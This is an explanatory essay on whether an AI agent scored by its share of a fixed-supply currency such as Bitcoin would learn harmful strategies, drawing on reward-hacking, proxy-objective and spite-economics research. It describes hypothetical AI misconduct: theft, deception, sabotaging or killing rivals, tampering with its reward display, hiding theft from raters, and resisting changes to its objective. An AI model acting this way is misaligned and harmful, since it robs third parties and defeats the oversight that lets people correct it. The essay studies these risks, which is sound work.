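# Would an AI system maximising its share of a fixed money supply learn harmful strategies?

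## A fixed supply of money and an agent told to own more of it

A currency has a fixed supply when its rules limit the number of units that can ever exist. Bitcoin, the best-known example, stops at 21 million coins. Dollars and euros have no such limit, and banks create more of them every day. Suppose someone builds an AI system and scores it by the fraction of a fixed-supply currency it owns. Apart from the few coins still to be issued, every coin the system gains must come from another owner. The system could conceivably score highest by robbing, sabotaging or killing the other owners.

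In a concrete version, a company gives an AI agent (a system that acts by itself over many steps) a wallet with 20,000 bitcoins, accounts at several exchanges and access to the internet. Once a day a program divides the agent's holdings by the coins in existence, about 20 million, and returns the result as the agent's reward:

reward = coins the agent holds ÷ total coins

The agent's share starts at 0.001. Each additional coin adds 0.00000005, whether the agent earned it by translating a contract or took it by guessing a pensioner's password. The company also has to make an important choice about whether the total includes all coins ever issued or only those that somebody can still spend.

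### How Bitcoin's supply stays fixed

Bitcoin is a shared ledger of payments. Many computers keep copies of it, and about every ten minutes one of a crowd of competing operators, the miners, adds a block of new payments and collects some new coins for the work. Bitcoins have no other source. The payment began in January 2009 at 50 coins a block and halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years, so the total is a geometric series:

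210,000 × (50 + 25 + 12.5 + …) = 210,000 × 100 = 21,000,000

(The true figure is slightly lower, because the smallest unit is a hundred-millionth of a coin and the halved reward eventually rounds down to zero.) The computers on the network ignore any block whose miner takes more than the schedule allows. The cap is a software rule that holds because users refuse to accept anything else. They could in principle all switch to software with a higher cap, but this would reduce existing holders' share of the supply.

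Miners have already produced most of the bitcoin supply. *Bitcoin has mined 20 million coins* (Garcia, 2026) reports that they produced the 20 millionth coin in March 2026. The last should follow in about 114 years. At the current rate of 3.125 coins a block, miners add about 450 coins a day, or about 0.8% of the supply a year. An agent that kept its 20,000 coins and acquired no more would see its share of the total fall from 0.1% to about 0.0992% in a year.

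Coins also drop out of use. Wang (2026), in *Bitcoin crosses 20 million BTC milestone*, counts roughly 518 that nobody can ever spend, including 50 from the first block and 100 that duplicate transactions overwrote in the early days. By Wang's reckoning, excluding these coins moves the 20-million milestone from a Monday to the following Tuesday morning. More coins are lost because their owners lose the private keys, the secret numbers needed to spend them. The ledger still lists these coins, and nobody can count them exactly because they look the same as coins whose owners have chosen not to spend them.

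### Falling prices are a separate matter

CryptoSlate's *When immortal AIs start saving in Bitcoin forever* quotes an entrepreneur who goes by Matty Tokenomics as saying that "BTC is deflationary because humans lose keys". He adds that immortal AIs would in theory never lose theirs, so the supply would stay stable. Followers of Bitcoin commonly use "deflationary" in this way, to mean that the supply shrinks. This is confusing because in economics deflation is a general fall in prices, which can happen without the stock of money shrinking.

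A fixed money supply tends to produce deflation in a growing economy. The two are linked by an accounting identity, M × V = P × Y, where M is the stock of money, V the number of times a unit changes hands in a year, P the price level and Y the quantity of goods sold. If M and V stay constant while Y grows by 3%, P has to fall by about 3%. But prices in a capped currency still rise if people lose interest in holding it. Deflation can also occur without a cap, if spending collapses.

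Changes in what a coin can buy don't directly affect the agent's score. An agent with 0.1% of all bitcoins has 0.1% whether a coin buys a loaf of bread or a house. Deflation could matter indirectly, because people who expect their coins to buy more next year are less willing to part with them, so an agent that wants those coins has to offer more for each one.

### Reward, and what a trained system ends up pursuing

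The obvious way to build the agent is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high numbers. The designer, as *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* lays out the steps, constructs a reward signal meant to express satisfaction with the agent and then writes an algorithm that learns to pick the actions with the highest expected reward. Q-learning, the simple variant with which the economist Itay Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, studies trading algorithms, shows the mechanics. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every pair of situation s and action a, its running estimate of the payoff from taking a in s. After each step it blends the old entry with what has just happened:

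new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry in the table, but occasionally tries another to see what happens. Goldstein points out that it needs no prior knowledge of its environment. The table also doesn't record whether an action is theft, so if the agent can transfer money out of a stranger's wallet and the transfer works once, the entry for that action goes up.

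*Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* uses "aims" to mean that a system makes choices and plans that lead to certain states of the world, as a chess program aims for checkmate. An agent can aim for more coins in this sense without being greedy. But even in this sense, a trained system may aim at something other than its reward. The training procedure uses the reward to adjust the system's parameters. When training stops, the system runs on the resulting policy (rule for choosing actions), and nobody needs to compute the reward any more.

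If the agent's share rose during training exactly when the balance on its screen rose, a policy that pursues the share and one that pursues the displayed balance would earn identical rewards, so the rewards would not favour either one. The two policies would behave differently only later, when the agent could tamper with the display. The policy that pursues the displayed balance would then change the number without taking anyone's money. Rewarding an agent for its share therefore does not reliably produce one that pursues its share, and the goal it learns instead can be harmless or harmful.

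According to The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the method relies on the agent getting reward only when it does what its designers want. When that condition fails, agents find unintended ways to score well, which researchers call specification gaming.

A company can also give an AI system this goal without training it on a reward for coins. The company can take a language model that somebody else trained for general use and instruct it to own as much of the currency as it can. The model's conduct then depends on what its earlier training taught it about following instructions and about stealing.

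### Three tests

Whether an agent of either sort would learn to do harm depends on three separate things:

1. Incentive: does harming others raise the score?
2. Discovery: can the agent find such an action?
3. Training: does training reinforce the action or punish it?

The incentive test should compare a harmful strategy, such as stealing a hundred coins, with the best harmless use of the same time and money, after accounting for the risk that the theft fails and the agent loses coins it already has. It is easy to make the mistake of comparing the theft with doing nothing, which obviously favours stealing.

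The strategies an agent can discover depend heavily on the actions available to it. A Q-learning program that can only buy, sell or wait will never break into a wallet, however well that would pay, because its table has no entry for that action. A language-model agent with a command line and an email account can try actions that nobody listed in advance. Bitcoin makes some of these unusually practical for software, since whoever has the key controls the coins and no bank can reverse a transfer.

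Designers can influence what the system learns during training. If a harmful action is rewarded in training, the procedure strengthens it. If the action fails, or overseers notice and penalise it, the procedure weakens it. If it never occurs in training, there is no direct signal either way, and what the system does when the chance arises depends on how it generalises from what else it learned. An agent that plans afresh each time from a stated goal can choose a harmful action that was never reinforced, so meeting the first two tests may be enough for harm.

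### What the agent might do

The candidate strategies run from the entirely ordinary to murder.

| Strategy | How the agent adds to its share | What other holders bear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earning | Sells goods or services for coins | Nothing; they chose the trade |
| Hoarding | Keeps every coin it receives | Little, unless many holders do the same |
| Price-fixing | Agrees with rivals, openly or tacitly, to charge more | Worse prices |
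| Deceiving | Uses false orders, false news or false promises | Losses on trades they would have refused |
| Stealing | Takes keys or passwords and moves the coins | The coins themselves |
| Disabling rivals | Breaks competitors' systems or access | Lost income, sometimes lost coins |
| Killing holders | Removes people who own coins or compete for them | Everything |

The top row shows that a fixed money supply does not by itself make everyone enemies. Competition for coins is zero-sum, so when the agent earns a coin, its customer has one fewer. But the customer is still better off for the trade, or would not have bought.

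The categories in the middle of the table are hard to separate, and research on ordinary trading programs already covers some of them. The computer scientist Michael Wellman (2016), in slides on trading agents, ranks their conduct by aggressiveness. Level two is deliberately setting off market movements to profit from them, level three is creating new openings by inventing instruments or fragmenting a market on purpose, and the top level is "malicious subversion of markets". His example of level two is spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them before anyone can accept them. The episode he charts, from a real prosecution, lasts about 0.6 seconds.

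A machine rival may be open to subtler deception. Image classifiers can misread a picture after a change too small for a person to see. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a Bank of England speech, Jonathan Hall asked whether a tiny movement in prices, accidental or deliberate, could similarly flip a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell". The Bank's financial policy committee warned, in a report covered by Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*, that models might learn that market stress gives them more chances to profit and then act to make such episodes more likely. Both the speech and the report describe what could happen, and neither is evidence that a model has done it.

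The bottom row also needs care, because killing a bitcoin owner moves no coins unless the killer gets the key. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a forum post with a small formal model, describes a market where one of the consumers is a superintelligent AI that can kill all the others and take their goods before trading starts. With bitcoin, killing helps the company only if it brings in the key, removes a competitor for later coins, or shrinks the total used to calculate the company's share.

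### Two relatives of the question

The paperclip maximiser is the best-known story about a machine with a badly chosen goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* quotes his description of it converting "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into factories. Sensible goals can also lead to disaster. *Paperclip maximizer* notes that an optimiser that set out to eliminate cancer could succeed by vaporising every human.

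A contributor to an online forum on AI risk proposed a variant of the paperclip maximiser: tell the machine to make paperclips *that cost one cent in the human economy*. The proposer argued that killing everyone would then fail, because it would destroy the economy that sets the price. A critic replied that this depends on how the machine determines the price. If it uses the last recorded sale, ending all sales would keep the price at one cent permanently. The proposer answered that the rules could require an active market, but the critic said the machine could set up programs to trade with one another at the right price forever. The proposer's broader idea was that a capable system should be able to work out that nobody could have meant for it to take full control of its own reward. The critic did not think this distinguished the variant from the original without much more work.

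The critic made the stronger argument about the mechanics, but the proposer had a point. A goal defined through an economy gives the machine some reason to maintain one, or at least the appearance of one. The share objective doesn't, because an agent that owned every coin of a currency nobody used any more would still have a perfect score of 1. However, the agent couldn't raise its score by trading with itself, since its holdings would stay the same.

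The other related argument, also made on a forum, is that algorithmic trading, the buying and selling of assets by software, is a better central example of AI risk than paperclips. Its proponent granted that nobody meant the paperclip story to be realistic, then looked for applications that are both likely to use the most advanced AI and especially prone to failure, and found that trading stood out. The search also had a practical purpose, since policymakers who take up AI risk will want a plausible example.

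One deliberately contrarian reply argued that great intelligence earns more by founding a company around a world-changing product than by trading, and that a trading program could not found such a company until it modelled the world well enough to act through the prices it moves. The reply added that high-frequency trading leaves no time for heavy machine learning, and that slower trading means competing with people who are already fairly good at predicting the future. A response to the objection about speed was that the learning system could run in the background and tune, or even design, the fast programs that place the orders. In a related exchange, one participant doubted that a trading system could ever change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Another replied that a trading firm leading in AI might always expect to profit from spending more on research with no thought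 for safety.

In another reply, a commenter brought up Bitcoin itself, which has no central intelligence but pays outsiders to design better chips and burn more electricity. The commenter could imagine miners buying weapons to defend the network and eventually filling the universe with mining machines. Somebody asked whether the cap had already prevented this, since miners will eventually receive only the fees that users pay. The commenter conceded that it probably had for Bitcoin, but said that other cryptocurrencies were by then using about half of all mining electricity. In that exchange, the fixed supply is a safety feature because it removes the reward for producing coins without end. It doesn't reduce the reward for acquiring coins that other people already own.

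## The arithmetic of a share: when a rival's loss counts as a gain

Let x be the number of coins the agent holds and y the number everyone else holds. The agent's share s is

s = x ÷ (x + y)

The share goes up when x rises, but also when y falls, so the agent can gain from other people's losses without receiving anything. With T = x + y for the total, differentiating the formula gives the effect of a single coin:

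| What happens to one coin | Rise in the agent's share |
| --- | --- |
| The agent gains a coin that nobody held before | (1 − s) ÷ T |
| Another holder's coin drops out of the total | s ÷ T |
| A coin passes from another holder to the agent | 1 ÷ T |

For an agent that holds a share s of the coins, destroying somebody else's coin is worth s ÷ (1 − s) times as much as gaining a coin that nobody held. That ratio is about 0.01 for an agent with 1% of the coins, 1 for an agent with half, and 9 for an agent with 90%, so the incentive to destroy grows with the agent's share.

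With a fixed supply, however, very few coins are held by nobody. One example is a coin whose owner lost the key, if the agent might recover that key. A newly mined bitcoin doesn't really qualify, because the schedule would have issued it to another miner anyway. For almost every coin, the useful comparison is between destroying it and taking it, and destroying it is worth only s times as much as taking it.

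The company's agent, which holds 0.1% of all bitcoins, would have to destroy a thousand coins to raise its share as much as stealing one would. To double its share, it could steal 20,000 coins or destroy about 10 million, half the total supply. For a holder with 90%, stealing and destroying are nearly equivalent, since getting to 95% would require stealing 1 million coins or destroying about 1.05 million. So a small agent has a reason to steal coins but hardly any reason to destroy them.

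### Which coins count

In this example, the agent holds 10 of the economy's 100 coins, person A holds 60 and person B holds 30. Destroying coins means wiping the only copy of the key. The example assumes that destroyed coins no longer count towards the total, which depends on how the company defines the total.

| Action | Agent's share if all issued coins count | Agent's share if only spendable coins count |
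| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Destroy B's 30 coins | 10% | 14.3% |
| Destroy A's 60 coins | 10% | 25% |
| Take B's 30 coins | 40% | 40% |
| Take A's 60 coins | 70% | 70% |

If all issued coins count, the total is constant, so maximising the agent's share is the same as maximising the number of coins it owns. The agent gains nothing directly from other people's losses. It could still profit from disabling a competitor. For example, if B also sold translations, B's customers might come to the agent once B's server was down, but the gain would then come from the extra coins the agent earned.

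If only spendable coins count, the agent would pay a hacker up to 3 of its coins to destroy B's 30, because 7 coins out of 70 is still 10%. If A also wanted the largest share, A would pay up to 18. The survivors split the benefit in proportion to what they already hold, so before any payment, A's share rises by 25.7 percentage points and the agent's by only 4.3. The agent would bear the expense and risk of an attack that mostly benefits A. Among 1,000 people with equal holdings, someone who destroyed one other person's coins would get 1/999 of the benefit.

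Since nobody can count the lost coins exactly, the company might leave out of the total any coin that hasn't moved for ten years. The agent could then raise its score by preventing other people from moving their coins, and would have to move its own from time to time. Counting every issued coin avoids this problem, but each coin issued to another miner would slightly lower the agent's share, so the agent would do better if mining stopped. Dividing by the full 21 million removes that incentive too.

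### Selling and stealing

Suppose B would pay up to 8 coins for a translation and buys it from the agent for 5. The agent's share rises from 10% to 15% and B's falls from 30% to 25%. B is still better off by the equivalent of 3 coins, because B wants coins for what they can buy.

B would refuse the same deal if B also cared only about its share, unless the translation helped B earn more than 5 coins later. Two share maximisers who held all the coins between them could never agree on a trade, since one's share can't rise unless the other's falls. If a third party also held coins, the two could cooperate at its expense.

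The agent's score would also rise by 5 points if it stole 5 coins from B. Harm pays when taking is cheaper than earning. Suppose the agent can either work for a week and earn 4 coins, or spend the week trying to steal B's 30, in which case failure would cost the agent its own 10. If the theft succeeds with probability p, the expected change in its holdings is

30p − 10(1 − p) = 40p − 10

Theft beats doing nothing if p is above 25%, but it beats working only if p is above 35%. Better locks lower p, and heavier penalties increase the loss from a failed theft.

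The agent is also unusually willing to gamble. If the total includes every coin issued, its score is proportional to its holdings, so it is indifferent between keeping 10 coins and taking an even chance of 20 or nothing. A person who had to live on those 10 coins would probably decline the bet.

### Hoarding, and a score without prices

The things the agent buys add nothing to its score, and the coins it spends lower that score, so it will spend only when it expects to get more coins back. A person may save for years and then buy a house, but the agent never has a reason to make that kind of purchase.

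The daily reward also gives the agent a reason to prefer quick gains, such as a theft that pays within the hour, over slower investments. Suppose it spends 100 coins on computers that return 120 coins a year later. Its holdings are 100 coins lower for 365 days and 20 coins higher after that. If the agent simply adds up its daily scores, it needs another five years to make up the loss, and longer if it gives later rewards less weight.

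An ordinary thief has some reason to worry that a spectacular theft will frighten people away from the currency and make the stolen coins worthless. This reason doesn't apply to the agent, because prices don't affect its score. A crash could even help the agent if it earns dollars for its translations, because each dollar buys twice as many coins when the price of a bitcoin halves.

### Growing faster than everyone else

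A share objective can change behaviour even when no one can hurt anyone else. *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2018) models two investors who each divide their wealth between two assets. In its numerical example, a risky asset doubles or halves in value each period with equal probability, and a safe asset keeps its value. An investor who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible in the long run should follow the Kelly criterion, which in this example means always keeping half of her wealth in the risky asset.

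The best portfolio for an investor who wants the largest expected share of two investors' combined wealth after one period depends on what the other investor does and how much she starts with. Suppose the other investor holds only the safe asset. Under the paper's formula, an investor with a tenth of the wealth should put everything into the risky asset, one with half should put in about 49%, and one with nine tenths should put in about 27%. In these cases, the richer the investor is, the closer she stays to her rival's safe portfolio.

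The benefit of a better return also depends on the agent's starting share, s. Lo and colleagues find that it is proportional to s(1 − s), which is largest when s is one half. An extra 1% on the agent's wealth adds about 0.001 percentage points to a share of 0.1%, 0.25 points to a share of 50%, and 0.09 points to a share of 90%.

An investor whose wealth keeps growing faster than everyone else's eventually holds almost all the wealth, however small the difference in growth rates. An agent that started with 0.1% of the money and grew ten percentage points a year faster than everyone else, continuously compounded, would hold half after about 69 years. It could do this without stealing anything. But by then, if only spendable coins counted, destroying a rival's coin would raise the agent's share half as much as taking it would, up from a thousandth as much at the start.

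*Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game* (Drokin and Zhitlukhin, 2019) studies a market in which investors compete for the payoffs of several assets. It proves that exactly one strategy meets its definition of optimal relative growth, which uses the logarithm of an investor's share of total wealth. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, an investor with that objective would never risk losing everything, while an agent scored on the plain share might.

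### Paying to hurt a rival

Biologists worked out much of the theory of relative success because natural selection depends on it. A gene spreads if its carriers leave more surviving offspring than average. In a population of fixed size, one animal's extra offspring take places that other animals' offspring would have had.

In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton suggested that this could favour spite in small populations. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, go through the argument. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours a behaviour if

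−C + R × B > 0

where C is the cost to the animal, B the benefit to others, and R how closely they are related to it compared with the population average. That average includes the animal itself, so in a well-mixed population everyone else is slightly less related to it than average. With N animals, R is −1 ÷ (N − 1). In a group of five it is −0.25. An act that costs the others 8 units then contributes +2 on the left-hand side, and selection favours it if it costs the animal less than 2. In a group of 101, R is only −0.01 and the same harm contributes 0.08.

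Patel and colleagues argue that this behaviour is selfish rather than spiteful. When an animal harms a competitor, the remaining animals face less competition, and the one that did the harm gets 1/N of that benefit. If the behaviour evolves, it's because the animal gains more from this than it loses. The same fraction applies in the coin economy, where each of N equal holders has 1/N of the money, so destroying a rival's coin is worth 1/N as much as taking it. Game theorists use "spite" more loosely, to mean accepting a loss in order to impose a larger one on a rival.

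One of their examples is an animal that claims more territory than it needs and so leaves less for others. The territory size that evolves is 1 ÷ (aN), where N is the population size and a is the fitness lost for each extra unit of land, so a population ten times larger evolves territories one tenth the size. But spite can also evolve in larger groups. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* presents a model in which individuals evolve to damage the environment that later generations will live in, even in local groups of 50, although this harms them too and they don't choose their victims. That result depends on how populations spread across space, which has no obvious counterpart among the owners of a currency.

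The economist Mark Schaffer applied the idea to firms. He started from the evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that no newcomer can beat once everyone has adopted it. The concept originally assumed an infinite population, where one individual's actions make no difference to the average. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended it to finite populations. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) then disputed Milton Friedman's conjecture that the firms that survive are those that maximise profit. A firm with market power can give up some profit in a way that costs its profit-maximising competitors even more, and may outlast them as a result.

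### Two firms and a price of zero

Suppose two firms sell the same product and have no costs. If they sell q1 and q2 units, the price is 12 − q1 − q2. The first firm's profit is

q1 × (12 − q1 − q2)

which is highest when q1 = (12 − q2) ÷ 2. The same goes for the second firm, so if both maximise profit, each sells 4 units at a price of 4 and earns 16.

Now the first firm raises its output to 6. The price drops to 2, so it earns 12 and its rival earns 8. It has given up 4 to cost the rival 8, which makes no sense for a profit maximiser. (Selfish mining in Bitcoin, where a miner accepts some wasted work so that other miners waste more, follows the same logic.) But a firm that wants the largest lead over its rival is maximising

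(q1 − q2) × (12 − q1 − q2)

and this is highest at q1 = 6 whatever the rival does. If both firms think this way, they sell 12 units between them, the price is zero and neither earns anything. A firm that cut its output back to 4 would earn 8, but its rival would earn 12, so it would fall behind.

Buyers' surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay, rises from 32 to 72. This gain of 40 is more than the 32 that the firms lose, so hurting a rival can benefit the public.

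Suppose two agents each want the largest share of the coins that *the two of them* hold. If profits are small compared with the pair's total, T, each coin of profit adds (1 − s) ÷ T to an agent's share, s, and each coin of its rival's profit subtracts s ÷ T. Agents that start with equal holdings therefore behave exactly like the firms that maximise their lead. If the rival sells 4 units, an agent with a tenth of the pair's coins sells about 4.2, almost the same as a profit maximiser. An agent with more than two thirds sells 8, which drives the price to zero, giving up all its own profit so that the smaller rival gets none.

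If the total includes all issued coins, including those the buyers hold, the incentive to hurt the rival disappears. A coin that the rival fails to earn stays with a buyer, so the agent's share doesn't change. The agent goes back to selling 4 units and earning 16. A company therefore gives its agent less reason to attack competitors if it scores the agent against the whole money supply rather than against one competitor.

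Firms can also end up at the zero price without trying to earn more than their rivals. When one firm sells 6 units and earns 12 while the other sells 4 and earns 8, a firm that copies the more profitable one will sell 6. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) showed that in markets like this one, with identical firms, imitation drives the price to the cost of producing one more unit. A training method that repeatedly copied the best performer in a group of trading agents could have a similar effect, even if each agent's reward was its own profit.

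Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) proved in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that the theoretical result no longer holds if the firms' costs differ even slightly. But when they tested this in laboratory markets, the original prediction still described the outcomes well.

Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to other games, including contests in which people spend money to win a prize and the use of common resources such as fisheries. These games may have no buyers to benefit. Suppose two players compete for 100 coins, and each player's chance of winning equals that player's fraction of the total spending. Players who maximise their own expected gain spend 25 coins each. Players who maximise their lead spend 50 each, which together equals the value of the prize. In *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests*, players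 also choose whether to pay to enter. The stable behaviour in a finite population is to enter more often and try harder than players would if they maximised only their own gain, and together the players can spend more than the prize is worth.

The same reasoning can favour violence. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) applies Schaffer's concept to small groups of players, such as the countries of one region, that can either accept a peaceful division of resources or fight. Players with evolutionarily stable preferences reject some peaceful divisions that players who cared only about their own payoff would accept.

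### Sabotage in contests

Economists have studied sabotage mostly in workplaces and other contests where rewards depend on rank. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) argues that when workers' pay depends on how they compare with one another, a smaller gap between high and low pay reduces uncooperative behaviour that hurts the firm. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) considers lobbyists who can either improve their own case or damage a particular rival's. It concludes that sabotage occurs mainly in contests with few competitors, because weakening one rival also benefits everyone else in the contest. The agent in the 100-coin economy would face the same problem if it harmed A.

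It's hard to collect data on sabotage, since people who do it try to hide it. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment on it with 336 students. In each group of four, one student acted as the employer and the other three as workers. The employer chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's prize and the two losers' prizes, which could be 0, 48, 96, 144 or 192 points. Each worker then chose an effort level from 0 to 100, which raised their own output, and a sabotage level from 0 to 50, which lowered both other workers' output. Effort and sabotage were both costly, and luck also affected output. The groups played 30 rounds.

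For workers who care only about money, the theory predicts sabotage equal to the prize gap divided by 12, so it should be zero with equal pay and 16 with the largest gap. The students' sabotage rose with the gap, but only about half as steeply as predicted. It averaged 5.7 when pay was equal and 11.0 when there was a prize to win. Some students harmed others for no monetary gain, while many who could have gained from sabotage held back. An AI system that cared only about its score would have no reason to hold back, so the theoretical figures may predict its behaviour better than the students' averages do.

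The main version of the experiment used neutral language and asked the workers to choose "numbers A and B". When Harbring and Irlenbusch explicitly called the second number sabotage, its average fell from 9.5 to 7.1. Most of the drop came under equal pay, where there was nothing to win and the average fell from 5.7 to 2.3. Under prizes it fell only from 11.0 to 9.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

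Letting the four players exchange messages worked better, reducing average sabotage overall to 4.4. One reason is that employers who could talk to their workers chose equal pay 60% of the time, compared with 29% otherwise, so there was often no contest to sabotage. Even when there were prizes, sabotage was lower with messages, at 8.2. The effect of messages had disappeared by the last round, when nobody had future cooperation to protect.

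Konrad's point about numbers has an important exception, because it assumes that a saboteur attacks one rival at a time. In the laboratory game, each act of sabotage hurt all the rivals at once, and Harbring and Irlenbusch report that group size made almost no difference in earlier experiments of the same kind. Suppose only spendable coins count and the agent, which holds 10 coins out of 100, finds a flaw in the wallet software that everyone else uses and destroys half of their coins. Its share rises to 10 out of 55, or 18.2%, the same share it would have if it had gained 10 coins that nobody held before. No other holder benefits, and the result is the same whether the other 90 coins belonged to two people or two million.

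## Why a share of money is a poor stand-in for what its designer wants

The company that gave its agent a wallet presumably wanted income from returning customers who pay for translations, and accounts it could show to a tax inspector. It presumably never wanted the agent to destroy half the world's coins. The agent's share of the currency is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that the agent optimises in place of what the company wants. The company has a good reason to use a proxy, because anyone can quickly calculate the share from the ledger, while finding out whether a stranger abroad lost money to the agent may take a court case.

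The share doesn't measure how the agent got its coins or what they are worth in dollars, which matters to a company that pays its rent in dollars. If an agent doubled its holdings while the price of a bitcoin fell by 90%, its score would double, but the company's holdings would be worth a fifth of what they were before.

The podcast producer 80,000 Hours gives a similar example in its summary of an interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A developer trains an AI model to run a small business and judges it by the money in its bank account. During training, the model tries stealing money and covering up the theft. If the people rating it don't notice, they mark its performance as unusually successful, and training strengthens this behaviour.

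### How optimisation uses up what the score omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general model of this problem. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then changes the world step by step toward the highest score the resources allow.

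If this process settles down, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it a little and putting the freed resources into an attribute that the objective includes, so the process wouldn't have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they score the system only on the first two. The squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. As the system optimises, the total of all four quantities rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two quantities the designers score.

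A version with two attributes fits the company. Suppose the company cares equally about coins and honest dealing, but its agent counts only coins. The squares of the two amounts can again add up to at most 100.

| Stage | Coins | Honest dealing | Total value to the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Best point for the company | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Further optimisation | 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
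| Highest score | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A weak agent that never gets past the second row looks like a success, so the company might reasonably conclude that the objective works and replace the agent with a more capable one, which reaches the fourth row.

The loss is small here because honest dealing can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It shows that for any level of value, however terrible, full optimisation will eventually take the person below that level if the minimum for an unnamed attribute is low enough, whatever algorithm the robot uses. The theorem requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. Diminishing returns can meet this condition, for instance if each extra coin matters less to the company than the one before.

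The model assumes that the objective never changes, but the person does better if they can revise it along the way. It also assumes that the attributes compete for resources, which is exactly true of the agent's coins and other people's coins because they add up to a fixed total. It's less true of honesty, since a translator who cheats customers loses their next order. An agent that counts only coins would therefore stay honest as long as honesty was profitable, which it might not be with anonymous strangers who will never buy anything.

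The attributes in the model are things the designer values, so other money holders' losses count only if the designer cares about them. If the designer didn't care who got robbed, share of money would be quite a good proxy for what it wants, and matching the agent's goal more closely to the designer's wishes wouldn't protect anyone else.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result describes where a long optimisation ends. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, instead look for proxies that can't go wrong at any stage. They call a proxy and the true objective *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that the two rank in opposite orders:

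proxy score of π < proxy score of π′, but true score of π > true score of π′

If no such pair exists, a higher proxy score never means a lower true one.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot can never raise it by making the house dirtier overall. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave things out if together they matter less than any single thing the score includes. The things left out of the company's score include strangers' savings and the company's right to trade, which surely matter more than a coin.

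The condition becomes far harder to meet once a policy can involve chance. Suppose the agent can do one of three things each day:

| Action | Coins | Value to the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sell a translation | 1 | 2 |
| Correct an old mistake for free | 0 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Counting coins is a hackable proxy, even though it never puts two of these actions in the wrong order and only fails to distinguish the last two. Suppose one agent sells a translation on one day in ten, at random, and otherwise does nothing. It averages 0.1 coins a day and is worth 0.2 a day to the company. Another agent corrects mistakes every day, which earns no coins but is worth 1 a day. Counting coins ranks the first agent higher, although the second is worth more to the company.

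Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy can almost always be hacked. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two objectives treats every policy as equally good. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly as well as possible are considered. But if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, such as the three fixed actions in the table, there is always some unhackable proxy that is simpler or more detailed than the true objective without being useless.

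The paper that proposes this definition of hackability acknowledges that the definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some excellent policy scores low on it, even though an agent seeking a high score would be unlikely to find that policy. The paper's example is a dishwashing robot that happens to solve climate change. A hackable proxy also doesn't always lead to hacking. The paper describes an earlier experiment in which researchers built faulty proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

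*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out Laidlaw and colleagues' less strict definition, which suits the coin agent better. The definition starts from a reference policy, such as running an honest translation business, under which the proxy and the true objective tend to rise together. The proxy is hackable if the policy with the highest proxy score has a lower true score than the reference policy. By this standard, the share objective could be safe for a program that can only sell translations but unsafe if the same program is given command-line access.

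### Whether almost any goal leads to taking

Some researchers think the exact objective hardly matters, because a capable agent would have reason to gather resources whatever its goal was. The idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones is called *instrumental convergence*. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot needs computing power and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it develops subgoals of acquiring more of both. Nick Bostrom made the same point about a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. In a passage quoted in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom wrote that it would often have reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to eliminate potential threats.

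The coin agent's objective already gives it a reason to want money. By this argument, it also has reasons to want other things, such as computers, continued operation and protection from anyone who might change its objective. In one respect it is worse for others than the chess robot, because it aims to hold money, while the chess robot spends it and so benefits the tutor it pays.

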